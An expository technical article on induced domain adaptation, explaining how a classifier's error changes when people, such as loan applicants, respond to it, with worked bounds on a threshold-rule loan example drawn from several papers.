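# Estimating how a classifier will perform on the population that responds to it, without repeated retraining

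## The classifier, the people it judges and the risk to be estimated

Induced domain adaptation is the problem of estimating how accurate a classifier will be on a population that has changed in response to it. A classifier is a rule that uses recorded facts about people to assign each person to one of two groups. A lender's classifier, for example, accepts or rejects applicants for credit. The lender fits the rule to records of earlier borrowers. Later applicants may know the rule, or the published score behind it, and some will act on that knowledge, so the applicants then differ somewhat from the borrowers in the records.

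Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects*, give the example of an applicant with a college education, an income of $6,000, savings of $20,000 and debts of $40,000. The score has a weight of +5 on savings and −10 on debt, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Each dollar moved takes 5 points off the score for lost savings and adds 10 for reduced debt. The score therefore rises, although savings minus debt stays at −$20,000. It is hard to say whether the applicant has become a better credit risk, because they have less interest to pay but no savings left for an emergency. The lender's records contain people with modest debts, but most of them had modest debts for some other reason.

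### Two distributions, two risks

Let X stand for an applicant's features (income, debt, savings) and Y for the true outcome, which is +1 for someone who would repay and −1 for someone who would default. A classifier h turns X into a prediction, h(X), of +1 or −1. The *source distribution*, D_S, is the joint distribution of X and Y before the lender deploys h. The *induced distribution*, D(h), is the joint distribution after people have responded to h. D(h) also depends on D_S, because another population would respond differently to the same classifier, but the notation omits this.

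D(h) describes a population that has finished adjusting. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that in the usual formalism, the population reaches its new distribution at some unspecified time after deployment and stays there until the next classifier is deployed. Drivers who follow a navigation system may adjust within hours, but loan applicants learn only gradually how a scoring model works. In the meantime, the lender faces a population somewhere between D_S and D(h).

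The *source risk* of h is its error rate on the source distribution, and the *induced risk* is its error rate on the distribution that h induces:

- source risk of h = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) from D_S
- induced risk of h = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) from D(h)

The lender can estimate the source risk from the records it already has, but it needs to estimate the induced risk, which is its error rate once people have responded to the classifier. This is difficult because the induced risk depends on h in two ways. A lender that raises its threshold changes both its predictions and the people it makes them about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) use the name *performative risk* for a model's expected loss on the distribution it brings about. Their definition allows any loss function. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, performative risk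 is the same as induced risk, and *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses the term in this sense.

Ordinary training aims at the *source-optimal classifier*, the one with the lowest source risk in the class the lender chooses from (all threshold rules on a score, say). The *induced-optimal classifier* has the lowest induced risk in the same class. It is much harder to find, because the lender would have to test each candidate on the distribution that candidate induces. A classifier is *performatively stable* if it is the best one on its own induced distribution, so that refitting on that distribution would return the same classifier. A stable classifier is not necessarily induced-optimal, because another classifier may make fewer mistakes on the distribution it induces.

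Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between these notions with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and without any forecast the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX. A forecaster announces the probability 1/2 + θX, which shifts the true probability by εθX in the same direction. Under squared error, the best θ on the old data is μ, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the θ with the lowest performative risk is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.200, 0.222 and 0.250. The forecaster does best by exaggerating, because a more extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. Even without exaggeration, θ = 0.2 has an expected squared error of 0.210 on the old distribution and 0.202 on the one it induces. People's responses can therefore lower a classifier's error as well as raise it.

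How much worse the source-optimal classifier does than one trained for performative risk depends on how strongly people respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* compares training for ordinary risk with training for performative risk, partly on 2018 data from California, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The two methods did about equally well when the response was weak, and training for performative risk did better as the response grew stronger. The data on people were real but the response was simulated, so the experiment shows that the gap can matter but not how large it usually is.

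### Three ways in which the distribution can change

The lender can estimate the induced risk much more precisely if it knows what kind of change to expect. Three kinds of change have established names.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of features | the probability of the label given the features | Applicants save more, and people at each level of savings repay as often as before |
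| Target shift, or label shift | the share of each label | the distribution of features within each label | More people become able to repay, and on paper they resemble those who always could |
| Posterior drift | the probability of the label given the features | nothing in particular | A bank charges a risky applicant more interest, and the higher rate makes default likelier |

Despite its name, covariate shift usually changes the share of people who repay as well, because more applicants now have the features of good borrowers. Its defining property is that the link from features to outcome stays the same. The interest-rate case comes from Perdomo and colleagues, and in it the applicant need not do anything. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar but benign case, in which a school district predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and spends more on them, so their chances improve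 while their past grades and home circumstances stay the same. They call this pattern, in which only the outcome responds, outcome performativity.

When people change their own features, the kind of shift depends on whether their true outcomes change too. *Improvement* is a feature change that also changes the true outcome, and *gaming* is one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues consider it natural to assume that people who adapt to a decision rule produce covariate shift, whereas Kehrenberg and colleagues write the standard model of strategic behaviour so that each person takes on new features and keeps the old label. If weak borrowers acquire the features of strong ones but remain weak, people with those features repay less often than before, which is posterior drift. Both descriptions are coherent but apply to different populations, and a lender that picks the wrong one will misjudge its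 risk even if it does the rest of the calculation carefully.

### What the problem owes to its neighbours

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers that must work on a target distribution different from their training data. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) study when a classifier trained on plentiful labelled data from a source domain can be expected to do well on a target domain with little or no labelled data. Covariate shift and target shift are standard settings in this field, which usually assumes that the target distribution does not depend on the analyst's choice of classifier. In induced domain adaptation, the target distribution D(h) arises only after the lender chooses a classifier h, and it depends on that choice. Nobody can draw a sample from D(h), with or without labels, before deploying h.

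In strategic classification, people respond to a classifier for their own gain. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters formalised this in 2016 as a game in which a designer publishes a classifier and each person then picks the features that maximise the benefit of the prediction minus the cost of changing. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' loan example, the benefit is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. The cost often grows with the square of the change, and it is infinite for a feature that cannot change, such as date of birth. Most papers in this field assume fully rational people and look for the classifier that does best against them. Liu and colleagues instead take a classifier as given and ask how its accuracy will carry over to the people who respond to it, without assuming that they respond rationally. They also let Y change together with X. In adversarial machine learning, by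 contrast, an attacker alters the input and the true label stays the same.

The practice of measuring risk on the distribution that a model induces comes from performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues represent the whole response as a map from models to distributions. Such a map can exist even when nobody is trying to game the model. For example, a traffic forecast can congest a fast road by sending drivers to it. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, and D(h) is the same object in different notation. Researchers in performative prediction mainly want algorithms that find a good model, and those algorithms need data on how the population responds, either from successive deployments or from a simulation. In induced domain adaptation, the analyst wants to estimate a given classifier's risk before the first deployment, using the source data and perhaps some belief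 about the response.

Deploying the classifier does not immediately remove the difficulty either. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a lender can see its applicants' new features straight away but may wait several years to see who defaults. It never finds out which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Origin, motives and four questions

Liu, Chen and Wei introduced the problem in a 2021 preprint, *Induced Domain Adaptation*. Liu, Chen, Tang and Zhang presented the version with the savings-and-debt example, retitled *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, at a 2022 workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) published the paper under the same title in the conference's main proceedings. The original title describes the problem more exactly than the later one.

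Liu and colleagues give three motives. First, models of how people respond are restrictive, because analysts find it hard to say what people want, people do not always act rationally, and the common assumption that only the features change may be false. Second, response data are missing, because a practitioner who expects the population to adapt cannot observe how it does so until the model is in use. Third, retraining a model from scratch can take too much computation, even when samples from the induced distribution are available.

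The argument from computation is the weakest of these for a lender. Refitting a scorecard with a dozen features takes almost no computing, and the lender loses more by waiting for outcomes and making bad decisions in the meantime. The other two motives are stronger, but together they leave little information for making an estimate. Suppose h makes no mistakes on D_S. If nothing restricts the response, every applicant's outcome might flip after deployment, giving an induced risk of 1, or nothing might change, giving a risk of 0. The source data are identical in both cases. Any estimate therefore needs some assumption about D(h), though it can be far weaker than a full *response model*, an explicit rule for how people change when they face a given classifier. The assumption could be a cap on the size of the change, for example in *total variation distance* (the largest difference in probability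 that two distributions give to any event), or a claim that the shift is of a particular kind.

Liu and colleagues then put four questions:

1. **Source risk to induced risk.** For a given h, how far apart are its error rates on D_S and on D(h)?
2. **Induced risk to minimum induced risk.** How much higher is the induced risk of h than that of the induced-optimal classifier, each on its own induced distribution?
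3. **The same for the source-optimal classifier.** How much does a lender lose if it trains in the ordinary way and ignores the response?
4. **Unavoidable error.** What is the least error that h must make on at least one of the two distributions, D_S or D(h)?

They prove upper bounds for the first three and a lower bound for the last. The answer to one question can be reassuring while the answer to another is poor. In the coin example, the naive forecaster's error falls by 0.008 on deployment but is still 0.002 above what the best forecaster would achieve. Likewise, a classifier may keep its accuracy after launch even though a much better one could have been used. The question about unavoidable error also has a practical side. Because people adapt slowly, the lender applies the same rule to a distribution close to D_S in the first month and to one close to D(h) some years later, and has reason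 to care about both.

### The loan example

A small artificial case, adapted from Liu and colleagues, makes it possible to check estimates against the true values. In this case, people respond to a threshold rule by changing their features within a limited budget. Every quantity has an exact formula, including those that a real lender could not see before deployment.

Each applicant has a score x, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and repays with probability x. The lender accepts everyone whose score is at or above a threshold t and rejects the rest. Accepting someone who would default and rejecting someone who would repay count as equally bad mistakes.

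Once the lender announces the threshold t, applicants above it have no reason to change their scores. A rejected applicant at distance d below t tries to move if d is less than B = 0.2. The attempt succeeds with probability 1 − d/B, and a successful applicant gets a new score drawn uniformly between t and t + (B − d). Applicants whose attempt fails keep their old score. A successful applicant rises by d to reach the threshold and by at most B − d beyond it, so no score increases by more than 0.2.

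When the threshold t is 0.5, an applicant at 0.45 is 0.05 short and succeeds with probability 0.75. If they succeed, their new score is between 0.50 and 0.65. An applicant at 0.35 succeeds with probability 0.25, and their new score is then between 0.50 and 0.55. An applicant at 0.25 is too far below the threshold to try. For any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, where the whole range of movement fits on the scale, one applicant in ten changes score.

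The example has two versions. In the improvement version, repayment depends on the new score, so an applicant who moves from 0.45 to 0.60 now repays with probability 0.60. The relationship between score and repayment is unchanged, so this is a covariate shift. In the gaming version, repayment depends on the old score. The same applicant repays with probability 0.45, and people just above the threshold repay at lower rates than their scores, which is posterior drift. Neither version is a target shift, because the applicants who move above the threshold change the distribution of scores among both repayers and defaulters. Both versions produce the same distribution of scores after deployment, so a lender that sees only the new applications cannot tell them apart until the loans fall due.

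## Bounding the change from its size alone

A lender that cannot tell improvement from gaming may still have some idea of how many applicants will change, and that is enough to bound the induced risk. If at most a share q of applicants change their features or outcome after the lender deploys h, the induced risk and the source risk differ by at most q.

The proof pairs each person before deployment with the same person afterwards. Because the rule h does not change, anyone whose features and outcome stay the same gets the same prediction, which is still right if it was right before and still wrong if it was wrong. Only the people who changed can alter the error rate. At worst, h was right about all of them and is now wrong about all of them, which raises the error rate by q. In the opposite case, it falls by q.

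In the loan example with t = 0.5, the source risk is 0.25 and one applicant in ten changes score, so q = 0.10 and the induced risk lies between 0.15 and 0.35. The true value is 0.25 in the improvement version and about 0.263 in the gaming version.

Knowing q alone is not enough to narrow this interval. Suppose applicants scoring 0.5 or more always repay and the others never do, so the lender makes no mistakes on the source distribution. If the movers are gaming, the lender then accepts applicants who will default. They make up a tenth of the population, so the induced risk is exactly q.

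Two simple refinements can tighten the bound. The lender can leave out people who change without crossing the threshold or altering their outcome, because its decision about them is as good as before. It can also replace q with the total variation distance between D_S and D(h), because the probability of any event, including a wrong prediction, changes by at most that distance. The distance is never larger than q and can be much smaller. For example, if two applicants swap features and outcomes, both count toward q, although the distribution is unchanged.

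Knowing who will move halves the width of the interval. The movers in the loan example had an average score of 0.433, so the lender was wrong to reject 43.3% of them, or 0.043 of the whole population. Subtracting those errors from the source risk leaves 0.207. The movers' errors after they respond can add between 0 and 0.10, so the new risk lies between 0.207 and 0.307. But the lender now needs to predict which applicants will respond as well as how many.

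### Measuring the shift with the classifiers themselves

Total variation distance is impossible to estimate from a finite sample when the features are continuous. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which predates the paper already described, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore replaced it with a coarser measure that captures only the differences a given class of classifiers can detect. Liu and colleagues apply a later form of this measure to the induced distribution.

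The *H-divergence* between two distributions is defined for a class H of classifiers, such as all threshold rules on the score. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the population, and that share can differ between the distributions. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. Two threshold rules disagree about exactly those applicants whose scores lie between the thresholds, so half the H-divergence is the largest change in the share of applicants within any interval of scores. In the loan example, the share of applicants scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 falls by 0.10, and the share scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 rises by 0.10. No interval's share changes by more, so half the H-divergence is 0.10.

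Theorem 3.1 of Liu and colleagues bounds the induced risk with this quantity. Let g be the classifier in H with the lowest *joint error*, meaning its error rate on D_S plus its error rate on D(h). The proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about someone, either g is wrong too or g and h disagree. The induced risk of h is therefore at most the error rate of g on D(h) plus the rate at which g and h disagree on D(h).
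2. By the definition of the divergence, g and h disagree on D(h) at most ½ × H-divergence more often than on D_S.
3. If g and h disagree about someone, one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree on D_S at most as often as the source risk of h plus the source risk of g.

Adding these up gives:

induced risk of h ≤ source risk of h + joint error of g + ½ × H-divergence between D_S and D(h)

In the improvement version of the loan example, the threshold 0.5 is the best rule on both distributions, with an error rate of 0.25 on each. The joint error is therefore 0.50, and the bound is 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.85. This is far above the true error rate of 0.25, and also above the 0.50 error rate of random guessing.

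The excess comes from steps 2 and 3 of the proof. Here g and h are the same rule, so they never disagree, but step 2 allows them a disagreement rate of 0.10 on D(h). Step 3 adds another 0.50 by summing their two error rates, as if they misclassified different people. Most of these errors are due to label noise. Four in ten applicants with a score of 0.6 default, and no rule based on the score can identify which ones. This noise raises every classifier's error on both distributions, and the joint error term includes both amounts.

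The table compares the example with the noise-free case, in which everyone scoring 0.5 or more before deployment repays and nobody else does.

| Version of the example | Source risk | Joint error | ½ × H-divergence | Theorem 3.1 | Source risk + q | True induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy repayment, improvement | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Noise-free, improvement | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
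| Noise-free, gaming | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without noise, the bound is reasonably good. The last row also shows why the bound includes the joint error. After gaming, some applicants just above 0.5 repay and others with the same scores do not, so no single threshold is right on both distributions.

Ben-David and colleagues assume that the joint error is small, but acknowledge that source data cannot confirm this, because the true labelling rule may agree with some classifier in H everywhere on the source distribution and differ from it on the target. They believe that such cases do not occur in realistic problems, given a rich enough class, because the labelling is "similarly simple" in both domains. That is plausible for the problem they studied, the grammar of newspaper articles and medical abstracts, but much less plausible for loan applicants, who have a motive to acquire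 the features of good borrowers without becoming better borrowers.

An analyst can estimate the divergence without any outcomes by mixing old and new applications and training a classifier from H to tell them apart. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the lowest error rate of any classifier in H on this task. In the loan example, the best threshold rule guesses "new" for scores of 0.5 and above. It misclassifies 50% of the old applications and 40% of the new ones, so e = 0.45 and the divergence is 0.20. (Their version compares single classifiers rather than pairs, but the two give the same number here.) With many features, finding the best linear separator is computationally intractable, so the analyst has to settle for a good one. A poorer separator makes the two populations look closer than they are.

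Their experiment tried the bound on real data. They trained a program to label words by part of speech on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using a million words of unlabelled text to estimate the divergence. With the original features, of which there were about three million, the estimated divergence was 1.80 out of a possible 2, and the program mislabelled 25% of words. A random compression to 200 features cut the divergence to 0.22 but lost so much information that the error rose to 56%. A compression that used words common to both kinds of text to line up the rest reached a divergence of 0.21 and an error of 22%. So the representation that did well on both training loss and divergence also had the lowest error. But the bound's numerical value was useless for the original features, because a divergence of 1.80 is compatible with almost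 any error rate, while their actual error was only slightly higher than the lowest.

A lender can estimate the divergence this way once new applications arrive. To estimate it before deployment, Liu and colleagues suggest simulating applications from a response model, or from several candidate models and using the largest divergence. This is sensible if the model describes only the applicants' features. If it also describes who repays, the lender can apply h to the simulated applicants and count its mistakes, which gives a more precise estimate than a bound.

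### The distance from the best classifier

Liu and colleagues' second upper bound, Theorem 3.2, concerns regret: how much higher is the induced risk of h than that of the induced-optimal classifier, here h\*? It compares two induced distributions, D(h) and D(h\*). Let J be the lowest joint error that any classifier in H achieves on these two. The bound is:

induced risk of h − induced risk of h\* ≤ ½ × (J + error rate of h on D(h\*) + error rate of h on D(h)) + ½ × H-divergence between D(h) and D(h\*)

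The error rate of h on D(h) is the induced risk of h, which is what the lender wanted to know. The theorem is therefore useful only to someone who has already measured or modelled it. Liu and colleagues think the theorem is most useful when a decision maker knows the induced risk of one available classifier and wants to estimate the lowest induced risk that any classifier could achieve.

Theorem 3.2 does not help there either. Theorem 3.1 holds for any two distributions, so we can apply it with D(h\*) as the source and D(h) as the target. The induced risk of h is then at most the error rate of h on D(h\*), plus J, plus half the divergence. Substituting this into the right side of Theorem 3.2 shows that that side is at least the induced risk of h plus a quarter of the divergence. But the regret can never exceed the induced risk of h, because the induced risk of h\* is not negative, so Theorem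 3.2 is correct but adds no information.

The loan example confirms this. In the improvement version, the induced-optimal threshold is 0.6, with an induced risk of 0.24, so the true regret of the threshold 0.5 is 0.01. The right side of the theorem is 0.64.

The share of movers does better on this question as well. Suppose that no classifier in H would make more than a share q of people change. The induced risk of h is at most its source risk plus q. The induced risk of h\* is at least its own source risk minus q, and its source risk is no lower than the lowest in the class. Hence:

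regret of h ≤ source risk of h − lowest source risk in H + 2q

For a source-optimal classifier, the first two terms cancel and the regret is at most 2q, or 0.20 in the loan example. This bound is still twenty times the true regret, but the lender can compute it before deployment from one assumption about how many people respond.

### A floor under the two error rates

Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on the larger of h's errors on the two distributions, D_S and D(h). Before deployment, p is the share of people who would repay and a is the share whom h accepts. After deployment, the same shares are p′ and a′.

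If 50% of applicants would repay and the lender accepts 60%, it must be wrong about at least 10%. In general, the source risk is at least |p − a| and the induced risk is at least |p′ − a′|. To get from p to p′ one can go by way of a and a′, so the triangle inequality gives |p − p′| ≤ |p − a| + |a − a′| + |a′ − p′|. Replace the first and last terms on the right by the two risks and rearrange:

source risk + induced risk ≥ |p − p′| − |a − a′|

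The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so at least one of the two risks must reach (|p − p′| − |a − a′|) / 2.

The bound is informative when outcomes shift a lot but decisions barely change. Suppose higher interest rates cut the share of people who would repay from 50% to 30%, while the applications look the same as before. The lender still accepts the same share of applicants, so its error rate must be at least 0.10 either before or after the change.

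When people respond by crossing the threshold, decisions usually shift more than outcomes. In the improvement version of the loan example, acceptances rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and repayments by only 0.013. The bound is (0.013 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.043, which every error rate satisfies because it is negative. Liu and colleagues state conditions that make the bound positive under covariate shift, but the loan example does not meet them.

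An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound here than the theorem does. After deployment, the lender accepts 60% of applicants and 51.3% would repay, so the induced risk is at least the difference, 0.087. This bound requires only p′ and a′. The theorem also requires both shares, but it compares each with its earlier value, and the resulting lower bound is negative.

Corollary 3.4 replaces the change in acceptances with the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions:

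larger of the two risks ≥ ½ × (|p − p′| − total variation distance between the feature distributions)

The step relies on the *data-processing inequality*. When one quantity depends on another through a fixed rule, its distribution cannot shift more than the other's. Because h computes its decisions from the features, the distribution of decisions shifts no more than that of the features, so the corollary is never stronger than the theorem.

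Liu and colleagues claim that the formula contains nothing that depends on the induced distribution, so a lender can compute it without deploying h. But it still contains p′, the share of people who would repay after deployment, and the feature distribution after deployment. Only the new acceptance rate has dropped out, and the lender could have observed that more easily than either of the other two.

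Under covariate shift, the chance of repayment depends on the features through a fixed rule, so the data-processing inequality applies to outcomes as well, and |p − p′| cannot exceed the distance between the feature distributions. The corollary therefore gives zero or less for every classifier and every response of this kind, and in the loan example it again gives −0.043. Its value can be positive only when outcomes shift more than features do, as in the interest-rate case.

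### How far people move

All the bounds so far treat an applicant whose score rises by 0.01 the same as one whose score rises by 0.2. In the loan example, the movers gain 0.133 on average, which is 0.0133 when averaged over the whole population. This is the *transport distance* between the old and new scores (also known as the Wasserstein distance of order 1), which is the smallest average distance that people must move to turn one distribution into the other.

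If the loss is smooth, so that moving a person by one unit changes the loss on that person by at most L, then the risk changes by at most L times the transport distance. This follows from pairing people before and after the population responds, as in the first proof, and averaging over the pairs. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) builds its results on this inequality.

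Suppose the lender publishes each score as a forecast of the chance of repayment and measures the forecast's squared error. In the gaming version, outcomes stay fixed, so each person's squared error changes by at most twice the change in their score. The mean squared error can therefore change by at most 2 × 0.0133 = 0.027. It actually rises by 0.002, from 0.167 to 0.169. The bound based on the share of movers is 0.10.

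The inequality fails for the error rate of a threshold rule, because that loss jumps at the threshold. An applicant who moves from 0.499 to 0.501 goes from rejected to accepted, and the decision may go from fully right to fully wrong. No finite L can bound this jump. In the noise-free example, if everyone within 0.01 below the threshold moves up to it without becoming able to repay, the error rate rises by 0.01. These applicants move 0.005 on average and make up a hundredth of the population, so the transport distance is 0.00005, and the rise in error is 200 times as large. If only those within 0.001 move up, the ratio is 2,000.

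People who respond to a threshold tend to move just far enough to cross it, so for a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions, a small transport distance does not guarantee a small change in the classifier's performance.

A lender that knows only the distance can still bound the induced risk by using a stricter loss. This loss also penalizes correct decisions within 0.15 of the threshold. The penalty equals that of a full mistake at the threshold and falls linearly to zero at 0.15 away. The stricter loss is never below the ordinary one, and it changes by at most 1/0.15 per unit of score. In the gaming version, its average on the source distribution is about 0.33, and the response can add at most 0.0133/0.15, or 0.09. The induced risk is therefore at most 0.42, a weaker bound than the 0.35 that follows from the share of movers.

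### Learning the share from people who have already responded

One way to estimate q is to try the classifier on a sample and see how many people respond. Rodemann and colleagues study the wider problem this raises, where a model is trained on a sample that may have reacted to earlier versions and is then applied to a population that also reacts. In one of their examples, a navigation app tests its route forecasts on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In another, German job centres give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training lowers that risk.

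They call the share of people in the sample who change the *performative response rate*, m/n, where m is the number who change and n the size of the sample. It serves as an estimate of s, the share who will change in the population. With a chosen level of confidence,

s < m/n + z × √( (m/n)(1 − m/n) / n )

where z is the matching quantile of the normal distribution, 1.645 for 95%. If 100 of 1,000 applicants in a pilot change, the lender can put s below 0.116. Its interval for the induced risk then widens slightly, from [0.15, 0.35] to [0.13, 0.37].

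The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the people in the pilot are a random sample of the population and respond as the population will. Both assumptions are doubtful. San Francisco is not a random sample of the Bay Area, and a rule that a lender tries on a thousand applicants prompts less gossip and attracts fewer paid advisers than one it applies to everyone.

The bounds in Rodemann and colleagues require a smooth loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, so they do not apply to the 0–1 error of a threshold rule. They also require a response that changes only a little when the model or the starting distribution changes a little. Under these conditions, the analyst does not need to specify how or why people respond.

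Suppose a model is retrained for several rounds on a sample that reacts to it, while the population stays the same. The bound on the model's excess risk, which is its risk minus the lowest that any model in the class could achieve, then has three parts. Two reflect the limited sample size n and the richness of the class, and both shrink as n grows. The third grows with m/n, where m is the number of people who change, and it disappears in large samples only if m grows more slowly than n. It can also grow exponentially with the number of rounds, depending on how sensitive the response and the training procedure are.

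Rodemann and colleagues read this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. That goes a little beyond the mathematics, because an upper bound that rises with m/n shows only that the guarantee weakens; the model's actual error may stay the same. They advise using the first model, from before any retraining, because it has the tightest bound, but it may not have the lowest error. They also recommend pooling the response rates from all rounds to estimate s more precisely. Their formula treats each person in each round as a separate observation, which exaggerates the precision if the same people respond every time.

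Their most useful idea is to consider what happens when both the sample and the population react. At worst they react in opposite ways, so that the sample makes the predictions come true and the population makes them false. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow the forecasts while drivers elsewhere do the reverse. The pairing argument extends this worst case to error rates. Suppose the lender measures an error rate of 0.25 in its pilot after the applicants have responded, and that 10% of them changed. The error rate in the pilot may have been as high as 0.35 before they responded. If 10% of the population then changes too, the error rate there may reach 0.45, before allowing for sampling error. A pilot in which people respond therefore removes the uncertainty about the response only if the lender has grounds to think that the population will respond in the same way.

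Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature 14 days later. From this rate they derive a bound of about 0.3 nats on the gap between the model's loss on the population and its loss on the training data. (A nat is the unit of logarithmic loss, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.) They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and the constants in their appendix give a larger bound. The records also contain no predictions that people could have responded to, so the 3% includes changes from any cause.

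In a second exercise, they simulate job centres that train between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and they assume that the training always works. The bound rises with the share of people trained. With the constants they report, however, the part of the bound that reflects the response is already 5.6 nats when 1% are trained, which is more than the roughly 5.3 nats that any model in the class they consider can lose on one person. The bound is this large because they have no information about how far anyone moves, so they convert the share of people into a distance by assuming that everyone who moves crosses the entire feature space.

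## When features change but their link to the outcome holds

The bounds so far assume the lender could be wrong about every applicant whose features change. A lender that expects covariate shift can get a tighter bound. If applicants who raise their score to 0.6 repay as often as earlier borrowers at 0.6 did, the lender can calculate its rule's error rate at that score from old records. It still has to estimate how many applicants will have each score after deployment.

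### Reweighting the old records

The *importance weight* of a feature value x, written w(x), is its density after deployment divided by its density before. A weight of 2 means that people with these features become twice as common. Proposition 4.1 of Liu and colleagues states that under covariate shift, and for any loss,

induced risk of h = average over the source distribution of w(X) × loss of h on (X, Y)

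This follows because the density of a pair (x, y) is the density of x times the probability of y given x. Deployment multiplies the first factor by w(x) and leaves the second unchanged, so each pair becomes w(x) times as common and its loss counts w(x) times as much. For the 0–1 loss, the lender adds up the weights of the old records that h gets wrong instead of counting those records.

In the loan example with threshold t, an applicant at distance d below the threshold stays put with probability d/B if d is less than B. A score at distance s above the threshold gains newcomers from every applicant whose budget reaches that far, and their density comes to 1 − s/B. The weights are therefore:

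- 1 for scores more than B below the threshold
- (t − x)/B for scores within B below it
- 2 − (x − t)/B for scores from the threshold up to B above it
- 1 for higher scores

With t = 0.5, the record of a borrower who scored 0.45 gets a weight of 0.25, and that of a borrower who scored 0.55 gets 1.75. Liu and colleagues' proof uses the same weights, but their written description of the model differs slightly. In the description, a successful applicant's new score can be up to |B − x| above the threshold, so someone at 0.45 could reach 0.75 on a budget of 0.2. The proof uses B − (t − x), as the loan example does, and only that range produces the weights above.

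The next table applies the weights to the threshold 0.6 in the improvement version.

| Scores | Decision | Average weight | Errors before, as a share of all applicants | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | reject | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | reject | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | accept | 1.5 | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| 0.8 to 1 | accept | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| All | | | 0.260 | 0.240 |

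Half of the applicants in the second row move to the third. The lender was wrong to reject more than half of these applicants in the second row, but in the third row it accepts them and is wrong about only a third.

### The improvement version in closed form

The same bookkeeping works for any threshold between B and 1 − B. A share B/2 of the population moves, starting from an average score of t − B/3 and ending at an average of t + B/3. Before the move, the lender wrongly rejects a share t − B/3 of these people. Afterwards it wrongly accepts a share 1 − t − B/3 of them. The response therefore changes the risk by B/2 × (1 − 2t). The source risk is t² − t + 1/2, so

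induced risk = t² − t + 1/2 + B/2 − Bt

The source risk is lowest at t = 0.5. The induced risk is lowest at t = (1 + B)/2, which is 0.6 for B = 0.2. The formula gives the induced risks used earlier, 0.25 at t = 0.5 and 0.24 at t = 0.6. In general, the source-optimal classifier's induced risk exceeds the minimum by B²/4. Thresholds outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8 can't do better, because their source risk is above 0.34 and at most a tenth of applicants move, so their induced risk stays above 0.24.

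At a threshold of 0.5, the response doesn't change the lender's risk, because the lender is wrong about 43.3% of the movers both before and after they move. Raising the threshold to 0.6 adds 0.01 to the risk on the old population, because the lender now rejects people between 0.5 and 0.6, who are slightly more likely to repay than not. But it also means that the applicants who move become more predictable. Their chance of repaying rises from close to even to around 0.667, and the response lowers the risk by 0.02.

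### Estimating the weights from new applications

Once new applications arrive, the lender can estimate the weights without waiting for outcomes. It mixes equal numbers of old and new applications, as it would to estimate the H-divergence, and fits a model for the probability that an application is new. The weight is this probability divided by the probability that the application is old. In the loan example with t = 0.5, about 64% of the applications in the mix with a score of 0.55 are new, so 0.636/0.364 gives the weight of 1.75.

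This estimate of the induced risk is reliable only if the covariate shift assumption holds. If the applicants were gaming the classifier, the estimate for a threshold of 0.5 would still be 0.25, while the true value would be about 0.263.

### A bound for one classifier

Before deployment, the lender may have a rough idea of how uneven the weights will be without knowing which scores will gain and which will lose. The average weight over the source distribution is always 1, because the new densities also add up to 1. By Proposition 4.1, the induced risk minus the source risk is then the average of (w − 1) × mistake, where "mistake" is 1 if h is wrong and 0 if it is right. That average is the covariance between weights and mistakes:

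induced risk of h = source risk of h + Cov(weight, mistake)

People's responses raise the error rate if they gather where h is often wrong and lower it if they gather where h is often right. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the variance of a 0-or-1 variable with mean r is r(1 − r). Hence:

|induced risk − source risk| ≤ √( Var(weight) × source risk × (1 − source risk) )

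In the loan example, the weights differ from 1 only within B of the threshold. Each side of the threshold contributes B/3 to the average of (w − 1)², so the variance of the weights is 2B/3, or 0.133. With a source risk of 0.25, the induced risk can differ from the source risk by at most √(0.133 × 0.1875) = 0.158, so it lies between 0.09 and 0.41. This interval is wider than the one from 0.15 to 0.35 that the lender gets from the share of movers alone.

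With the same weights, however, the new bound is tighter for an accurate classifier, one whose source risk is below about 8%. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source distribution makes none on the induced distribution either, provided every new feature value already occurs in the source. In the noise-free improvement version, the new bound is therefore exactly 0, which is the true error rate, while the bound based on the share of movers is 0.10.

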